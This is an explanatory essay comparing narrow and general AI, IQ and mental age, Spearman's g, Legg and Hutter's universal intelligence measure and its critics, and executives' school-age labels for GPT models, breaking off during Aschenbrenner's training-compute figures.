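# General and Narrow AI, Degrees of Intelligence, and the Comparison with a Growing Child

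## What narrow AI, general AI and mental age mean

Narrow AI usually means a computer system that performs one task or a small range of tasks, however well it performs them. General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and whether a single ability underlies it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. People also often compare AI systems to humans at a particular age or stage of education, such as a toddler, a high-schooler or someone with a PhD. Intelligence may be many capacities that need not increase together, though these terms and comparisons suggest that it is a single quantity.

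GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the difficulty. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts failed. Astra scores 96.0% on it, according to Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the test, lists PhD-level experts at 69.7%. Neither source is first-hand, but the gap between the scores is large.

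The same model does badly on questions that need no schooling. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why somebody stops running after a bus. Astra got 53.6% right at its highest reasoning effort. Twenty human annotators, who also had to answer in their own words, got 93.1%. Some of that lead comes from how the test was made, since a question was kept only if reviewers in three successive rounds agreed on its answer, and 85% of the drafts were dropped.

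Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found a similar weakness with plainer material, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The benchmark includes only items that three annotators had solved. Astra, with three tries at each, solved 65.6% of the items and 27.5% of those that asked it to count. Su and colleagues had already removed the items that models solved reliably, so these percentages show where the model fails but are a poor guide to how often it misreads an everyday picture.

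Astra can solve some puzzles that people find easy. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software for connecting a model to the games. OpenAI reports 99.9% with different software. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard showed a successor, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

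Whether Astra is smarter than a high-schooler depends on the task. Most high-schoolers would do little better than guess on the science questions, but most would presumably understand about the bus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance". That phrase makes sense for a single test, where a model can score above the human average. When there are many tests, each has its own human level, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

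### Narrow and general AI

The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, attribute this limit to its design, because a chess program lacks both the data and the architecture to succeed in other domains.

Programs that learn can be just as narrow. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (Kanaya and Magine, 2024) gives the example of a system that plays the board game Go. Its developer states the objective in mathematical form, and the system receives a score after each game and adjusts itself to score higher next time. However strong it becomes at Go, it cannot play chess, because it was never rewarded for playing chess.

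The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the label "narrow AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Narrow AI, he wrote, "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", and does so at human level or better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people rank narrow AI below humans even though it often beats them at its own task. The usual ranking must therefore rest on breadth rather than skill. Kurzweil expected engineers to combine methods gradually until narrow systems became broad and flexible. On his account, narrow and general systems are earlier and later stages of the same development.

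The term AGI has two origins. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Few people took it up. In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book of papers on AI's original, broad ambition, and chose the same three words after Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested them. Kanaya and Magine credit the term to that book and describe its aim as a single system that can do many things without anyone specifying, or explicitly training for, each task in advance.

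That aim does not mention humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Goertzel, who calls AGI an abstract notion with no intrinsic tie to human characteristics; researchers concentrate on the human level because it gives them a concrete target. Many now define AGI by that target. A 2025 statement by Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and some other definitions go further by attaching scores.

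Large language models such as Astra fit poorly into the old contrast between narrow and general AI. Kanaya and Magine note that one could still call them narrow because their basic training has a single objective, predicting the next piece of text. But models trained this way can do an open-ended list of tasks. Most people use the words to describe what a system can do, and by that standard Astra is plainly not narrow. Whether it is general depends on how much breadth we require and whether gaps like those Guo and colleagues found count against it.

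### Mental age and the intelligence quotient

Comparing a mind with a child of a certain age began as a practical measure. The French authorities wanted a way to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching, and in 1905 the psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon produced a test of thirty short tasks, ranging from very easy to hard. In their 1908 revision, they sorted the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. For example, most three-year-olds could point to their nose, eyes and mouth, and most children near the end of primary school could explain abstract words such as justice.

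A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score on a test. It expresses the score in years but doesn't show which tasks the child passed. Two children can reach a mental age of ten by passing different tasks, one stronger with words and the other with numbers.

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. His reason was that a gap of two years means more in a small child than in a big one. The American psychologist Lewis Terman later multiplied the result by 100, which gives the familiar form:

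intelligence quotient (IQ) = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

A child of 8 with a mental age of 10 has a quotient of 100 × 10 ÷ 8 = 125. A child whose mental age is two years behind has a quotient of 60 at age 5 and 83 at age 12.

The formula does not work well for adults, because average scores on such tests stop rising somewhere in the teens while age keeps increasing. Someone who continues to perform like an average 16-year-old has a quotient of 100 at 16, 50 at 32 and 25 at 64, without any loss of ability. A gifted adult may also score higher than the average person does at any age, so that no mental age corresponds to the score.

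David Wechsler, whose adult test appeared in 1939, stopped dividing mental age by actual age. His method compares a person with others of the same age and places the result on a bell curve centered at 100. One standard deviation, the standard measure of spread, is now usually 15 points. An adult IQ of 125 means the person scored higher than roughly 95% of people the same age, and it doesn't measure years of mental growth.

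The quotient is meaningless for an AI system, which has no childhood age to divide by and no age group to be compared with. A mental age on one particular test does make sense. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in about 2021 an early OpenAI model scored 55% on grade-school arithmetic problems on which children between nine and twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the company's best model solved such problems easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. AI tools of that time were also notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A mental age based on the SAT would have been somewhere in the late teens, while one based on spelling would have been far lower.

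### The general factor and the abilities beneath it

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published evidence that scores on different tests are related. He compared schoolchildren's standing in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart, and found that children above average in one of these tended to be above average in the others. If the scores were unrelated, a single figure for a person's intelligence would be an arbitrary average.

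Later work has supported him on a large scale. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the correlations between mental tests are overwhelmingly positive across test collections, populations and cultures. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that one hidden variable produces it, and named it g, for general intelligence.

Researchers usually measure the pattern by extracting a principal component, which is a weighted sum of all the test scores. The first component uses the weights that spread the test-takers out as widely as possible, for a fixed overall size of the weights. Each later component does the same with the differences that the earlier ones don't capture.

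In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, or total spread, in scores. For example, if each of ten tests correlates at 0.4 with every other (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the first component's share is (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10, or 46%. With no correlation at all, it would be 10%. The share reflects how strongly the tests correlate but doesn't explain why they do.

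Krakauer therefore distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the component itself, a statistical regularity that hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g is a supposed cause of that regularity, a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate, and rival explanations do without one. The regularity is robust whichever explanation is right. Krakauer cites work in which independently built test batteries yielded general factors that correlated with one another above 0.95, so the choice among tests that psychologists use on people barely changes how people rank.

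Roughly half of the variance still lies outside g. It shows up in a person's ability profile, which lists their score on each ability before any averaging. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after three psychologists, arranges these abilities in layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom and a handful of broad ones above them. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), visual processing and memory. John Carroll, who surveyed decades of such studies in 1993, put g at the top, but John Horn never accepted that layer. In CHC terms, Astra's science score draws mainly on knowledge and reasoning, and its trouble with egg trays seems to be a problem with visual processing.

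AI researchers use "general" to describe the breadth of one system. In psychology, as Krakauer stresses, it describes correlations between abilities, not the number of them. Those correlations exist only across a population, so nobody can compute the general factor, g, from one person's results. Pocket calculators of different speeds would show a strong general factor on a battery of arithmetic tests, since the fastest at addition would also be fastest at division, yet each would be as narrow as Deep Blue. Conversely, a population of people who could each do hundreds of things, with skills that varied independently, would show no g despite their breadth.

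### Three claims inside "smarter"

Calling one system smarter than another, or placing it at the level of a twelve-year-old, can involve three different claims. They need different evidence.

**The assumption that minds form a ranking** is that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this assumption and reject it. Ranking two minds is easy when one does better at everything, but when each does better at something, the order depends on how the abilities are weighted. For example, a hypothetical high-schooler might score 25% on the science test by guessing among four options, and match the annotators' 93.1% on the visual one. Astra scores 96.0% on science and 53.6% on the visual test, so it ranks above the high-schooler only if science counts for more than about 36% of the total. Among people, the positive manifold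 mostly avoids this problem, because almost any sensible weighting gives a similar order. Whether it also does so when people are compared with machines is an empirical question.

**The steps have a size.** A ranking gives an order but no distances, and one needs distances to claim that a model improved as much this year as last year, or that intelligence is growing exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that an exponential curve presupposes an ordering of intelligence on its vertical axis. It also presupposes a fixed scale, since stretching the axis can turn the curve into a straight line. Mental age seems to supply a unit, the year, but a year of growth at four is not the same amount as a year at fourteen, which is why Stern divided mental age by chronological age. IQ points are equal only by construction, because test-makers fit people's rank order to a bell curve.

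Binet and Simon's age levels worked because most children manage the tasks for six-year-olds before the tasks for ten-year-olds. If every mind mastered tasks in the same order, minds could be ranked by how far they had progressed, and a system with a given mental age could do every task up to that level and none beyond it. But a ranking does not require a common order. For example, a decathlon ranks athletes by points, although they do not all master the ten events in the same order.

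The comparison with a growing child depends heavily on this common order, and Astra fits it badly. OpenAI reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose development it funded, as Vellum points out. Schools teach children to count objects in a picture before they teach mathematics of that kind. The missing step may be sight, though, rather than arithmetic. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from the models they tested and attributed 53% to errors in perception and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

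## The view that intelligence is one scale

Ranking every mind on one scale requires a rule for combining performance on many tasks into a single number. The choice of rule matters little when psychologists test people, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others (the positive manifold), so most weightings give similar rankings. A scale that includes mice and machines cannot rely on that finding. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a rule meant to cover any mind.

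### A formula for any agent

Legg and Hutter looked for what ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, had in common. In their summary, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. An environment is any situation, game or problem that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The definition covers an agent's results, whether they come from one ability or many, so a single scale of intelligence does not require a single underlying ability.

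One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. The agent's intelligence combines its rewards in this game with its rewards in every other environment:

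Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent: a rule that gives its next action after any history of observations and rewards.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable ones, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. If perfect guessing in the coin game earned exactly 1, always guessing one head would earn 0.5 on average.
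- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The length depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
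- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

The weights have to be unequal, since infinitely many equal ones would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments most of the weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Nearly everybody continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but the people who write intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter chose their weighting so that an agent that reasons this way does well on average.

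Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents, with one that acts at random in last place. Deep Blue also scores very low because chess, where it excels, has a small weight and it scores little elsewhere. They remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward ranks above Deep Blue, and a version with a longer memory ranks higher still.

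Planning raises the score further. In another of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times as much. An agent that looks only one turn ahead has no reason to climb.

AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter say their measure allows agents to be compared directly "on a single scale", but they do not know where people would rank on it. Because much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, they suggest that people might not score especially high compared with some learning programs.

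### Mice, Einstein and machines

The best-known picture of the scale comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that people usually imagine intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because those are the minds they deal with. He drew a longer line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left, these two humans close together a little further along, and a long stretch to the right for possible machines.

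Yudkowsky places the humans so close together because of how their brains are built. He argues that Einstein and the dull man both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by minor genetic "tweaks", while both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. The list of parts is weak evidence, since chimpanzees have all three as well, but few people would dispute that two humans are more alike in design than a human and a chimpanzee.

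When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". They may have had different distances in mind. Yudkowsky was measuring how much brains differ in design, and a small difference in design can produce a large difference in achievement. If the line showed contributions to physics, the dull man and the chimpanzee would both be at zero, and Einstein would be far from both.

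Yudkowsky also argued that intelligence could go well beyond Einstein's. He wrote that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This is good evidence that evolution did not bring human arithmetic close to its limit. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is a single scale, because a pocket calculator is far better than people at multiplication and can do almost nothing else.

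The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted this picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). He concluded that AI would take much longer to get from the level of a mouse to that of an average person than from there to Einstein's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his expectation that a machine would match a human, then the combined intellect of humanity, and finally attain "strong superintelligence". But even if the gap between an average person and Einstein is small on this scale, AI might not cross it quickly. Scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everybody shares, and engineers might find the rarer abilities harder to reproduce.

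I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, helped shape the idea that the scale extends far beyond human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

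Good's definition doesn't require weighting different abilities, because a machine that surpasses everybody at everything ranks first under any weighting. A scale becomes relevant when machines start to design better machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, whose key assumption is that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields the same proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This assumption treats intelligence as a quantity with units.

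Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the output doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below 1, the reaction would have died out. If every unit of improvement in an AI system made possible a further half unit, the gains would shrink and add up to only two units. If it made possible two further units, the gains would double at every step. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that can be counted the way physicists could count neutrons, though a machine might speed up AI research by getting better at that work alone.

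Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that generality "admits of degrees" in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Deep Blue, a chess program, could not even play checkers. The learning method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could also master chess, and a variant of it learned to play Atari video games. The generality in this case belongs to the method rather than to any one trained program. Humans are more general still, having built moon rockets although their distant ancestors made nothing harder to build than spears.

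They want to measure how much a mind can learn, rather than how much it knows. They compare Alice, who moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, with Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could plan the streets of another town.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim on this page that all minds fall on a single line. They say no mature formal theory of generality exists, and that they cannot quantify challenges and environments well enough to give one. They mention Legg and Hutter's definition only in a note. Their examples are easy to order because one member of each pair has by far the wider range. Two minds with different ranges could both be much more general than Deep Blue without either being more general than the other.

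### How the weights change the order

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the first environment has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, A is ahead:

A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

B: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

Swapping the weights puts B ahead by 0.68 to 0.41, although neither agent has changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same complaint about any such formula, arguing that for every model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible gives a very different figure.

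Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid an arbitrary choice by deriving the weights from complexity. But complexity depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A well-known theorem limits this dependence. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and every weight by at most a fixed factor.

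Changing a weight by a fixed factor can still reverse a ranking. In the example, one extra bit for the first environment would halve its weight from 0.7 to 0.35. If the second weight stayed at 0.3, B would lead by 0.38 to 0.375. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems as long as the machine was simple.

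Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be. They described an environment that gives no reward from then on if an agent's first action matches AIXI's, and full reward from then on if it doesn't. It is possible to choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI, the perfect agent by the original measure, then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. With a related construction, they brought any computable agent close to the top score, including one that does nothing. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

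Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their constructions unnatural. Excluding such machines is the obvious remedy, but it requires a definition of "natural" that nobody has managed to give. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that the calculation never converges on an answer. Another proposal is to require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that somebody then has to choose the standard.

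Requiring short translations between machines would not exclude much. Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose weights make it optimal to follow one arbitrary routine as long as the routine's expected reward stays above, say, a thousandth of the maximum. That machine can imitate an ordinary one with about ten extra bits.

The preference for simple environments is open to question even if everyone agrees on the machine used to measure simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. The razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, so someone could accept it and still want to weight tasks by how often they come up or how much depends on them.

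With this choice, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine an agent's score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex than that, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. Tasks involving graduate chemistry or photographs of egg trays presumably take far more than that to specify, so the tasks on which Astra and a high-schooler differ most would hardly affect their places on the scale.

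A top score would not guarantee good performance on Earth either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of this particular world. Google's driving software would be a better driver, though it would perform worse in almost every other environment.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a practical test by sampling environments from one simple reference machine. They accepted that the choice of machine was a concern, and found that minor changes to the machine gave similar results. This is some evidence that the ranking of a few learning programs can stay the same under such changes. It does not cover very different machines or comparisons between a program and a person.

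### When one system is better at nearly everything

Supporters of a single scale can reply that many comparisons do not depend on the exact weights. If one agent does better in almost every environment, every reasonable weighting ranks it first. For example, if agent A leads by 0.3 on most tasks and trails by 0.6 on the rest, it stays ahead overall as long as the tasks where it trails carry less than 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or one third, of the total weight. People who disagree widely about the weights could therefore still agree that A ranks higher.

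Several of Legg and Hutter's rankings rest on this kind of advantage. For example, the learner with the longer memory can exploit every regularity that the simpler one can, and more. They admit that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. Bostrom relied on a similar advantage when he wrote in 2014 that the most advanced AI was below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He knew that calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess, but a machine could score higher than a human only on a metric that gave such skills enormous weight.

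The reply needs the words "almost" and "reasonable" because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. For any two agents that act differently, one can describe an environment that, once their actions first differ, rewards only the agent that would otherwise have lost. Such environments are contrived, and most people would give them almost no weight, but doing so requires a judgement about which tasks should count. The formula was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

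Once we accept that judgement, the reply lets us rank people above mice and Deep Blue, and it would let us rank Good's ultraintelligent machine above people. We can also rank a new AI model above its predecessor if it does better on nearly every test. A combined figure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests that models' scores do rise together, but we need evidence to tell how often.

The reply does not settle the comparison between Astra and the hypothetical high-schooler, because Astra leads only if science counts for more than about 36% of the total. A research laboratory would probably give science more weight than that, while the maker of a household robot might well give it less, and neither choice is unreasonable. If a later model kept Astra's science score and also beat the high-schooler on the images, both would rank it above the high-schooler.

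## The view that AI grows up like a child

People who describe an AI system by an age or a school year usually picture what a toddler or a high-schooler can do and say which the system resembles, rather than weighting test results. Some engineers have also tried to build machines that start out like infants and learn from a teacher. Forecasters have treated school stages as steps and estimated when AI will reach the next one. Some people who train language models talk about bringing them up. Any of these ideas can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a machine could learn the way a child does and still master calculus before it could count eggs.

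### A machine that starts as a child

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a machine to succeed at the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would take fifty years to write that much, if they discarded nothing.

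Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and educating it until it simulated an adult's. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that is right, the starting program can be short, and the teacher supplies most of the rest. He assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

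Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure in place of heredity and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it instead of relying on random mutations.

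The machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Turing pointed out that defining reward and punishment this way does not require the machine to have feelings. He also saw that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little information. If each word of a poem came from a list of about a thousand, a pupil would need ten yes-or-no answers to find one word, and some two thousand for a poem of two hundred words. The teacher would therefore have to use language as well. Turing taught a simple child machine of his own a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

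Turing could not decide whether researchers should begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine the best available sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He recommended trying both. Deep Blue came out of the first approach. Robot builders later took up the second, calling it developmental robotics. In 1993, Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work on Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and arms. They expected a humanlike mind to need a humanlike body and extensive contact with people.

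Juyang Weng and colleagues set out the general idea in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001). Engineers normally study a task and then write a program for it. Weng and colleagues wanted them instead to write a developmental program without knowing which tasks the robot would face, so that the robot would have to learn them through its own sensors and movements. This is the strongest argument for engineers to use the child as a model, because someone who does not know the tasks cannot build a system for only one of them.

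Language models follow Turing's plan in part. They start with almost no knowledge of any language, learn from examples, and later get further training with rewards. But they learn from far more text than a child could ever read. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, notes in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 80,000 years to read that much.

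AI models also learn differently from people. Aschenbrenner writes that a model in training in effect skims a mathematics textbook at great speed, while a person reads a couple of pages, thinks about them, talks to a friend, tries some problems and fails, and eventually understands. He wanted AI companies to find training methods closer to how people learn, partly because the companies were running out of text.

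### Ages and school stages as grades

In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at a London contest that it was human, in five-minute typed conversations. Its programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and odd English. No test had shown that the program performed like a 13-year-old.

Eight years later, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine talked to LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, and came to believe it was sentient. Google rejected the claim. Lemoine told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. He was describing his impression of the model, and he mentioned physics because the child's age alone did not match what he saw.

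Company executives have since used school stages to compare one product with the next. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said at Dartmouth College in June 2024 that GPT-3 had "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and that GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, according to Digital Trends. She expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When her interviewer asked for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

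OpenAI released GPT-5 fourteen months later. At a briefing before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first to feel like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Aschenbrenner had also graded the earlier models in 2024, and the three lists do not match.

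| Model | Murati, 2024 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | no grade | preschooler | no grade |
| GPT-3 (2020) | toddler | elementary schooler | high school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | smart high-schooler | smart high-schooler | college student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | no grade | no grade | PhD-level expert |

Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman had all worked at OpenAI, and the ages they gave GPT-3 range from about two to about sixteen. Murati puts it below the preschool level that Aschenbrenner gives GPT-2, an older and much weaker model. They may have had different versions in mind. Aschenbrenner specifies the "clunky old GPT-3" of 2020, while Altman may have been thinking of the improved GPT-3.5 behind the first ChatGPT. That would explain some of the spread, but probably not all of it.

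Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman agree that each model was ahead of the one before, so their labels are some evidence for a ranking. They are almost no evidence about the size of the steps. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, Murati's labels rise by about fourteen years and Altman's by about four, so predictions about the next model would differ greatly depending on whose labels were used.

A grade level is more informative when it refers to a particular test. The SAT is written for high-schoolers, and Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 scored better than the vast majority of them, so "high-school level on the SAT" is a factual statement. It may even be more useful than a raw score to parents and teachers, who know from experience what else high-schoolers with such scores can usually do. It would mislead them only if they expected the model to have a high-schooler's other abilities too.

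"PhD-level" is harder to define. A 2024 opinion piece in The Dartmouth, Dartmouth College's student newspaper, suggested that Murati's phrase meant only a higher score on 448 multiple-choice science questions. GPQA Diamond is a subset of these questions. People earn a doctorate by completing several years of original research in one field. Answering hard questions is only part of that work, so a test like this leaves out most of what a doctorate certifies.

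The claim also became broader. Murati had limited it to specific tasks, but at the launch of GPT-5, Altman promised "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need". No human has expertise that broad. OpenAI's own results were more modest. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that on an internal test covering more than forty occupations, the model matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, GPT-5 still gave confident answers about the missing pictures 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for its predecessor, o3. The same post compares GPT-5 to a friend with "PhD-level intelligence", in a passage about the model's conversational style.

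Such phrases help sell the product. Customers without technical knowledge hear that the new model is worth paying for, and investors hear that the next one will be better still. The news report *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* noted that OpenAI was trying to raise huge sums at the time. *The Dartmouth* complained that such talk draws audiences' attention to what AI might do one day and away from what it does now.

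School stages encourage this because children normally move on to the next one. Someone who hears that GPT-4 is a smart high-schooler will probably expect a college student next, and may treat the company's schedule as almost inevitable. A chess player's rating of 1,800 doesn't lead people to assume that the player will reach 2,400.

### Aschenbrenner's calculation

Aschenbrenner put a date on this expectation, arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He used AGI to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, a narrower target than matching humans at most cognitive tasks.

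Aschenbrenner began with what had impressed people about each model when it was new. GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences and, in one sample picked from several tries, a half-coherent story about unicorns. It could barely count to five. GPT-3 could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic and write simple poems. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly complicated code and solve difficult problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Aschenbrenner asked at what age a child would have impressed people by doing the same things, and compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler.

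Next he looked at how much larger each training run had been, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. The size of a run is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

| Model | Operations used in training | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | about 3 × 10²³ | about 75 times |
| GPT-4 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 27 to 133 times |

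The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was 2,000- to 10,000-fold, though Aschenbrenner gives 3,000 as the lower figure. He counts such increases in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a 10,000-fold increase is four orders of magnitude.

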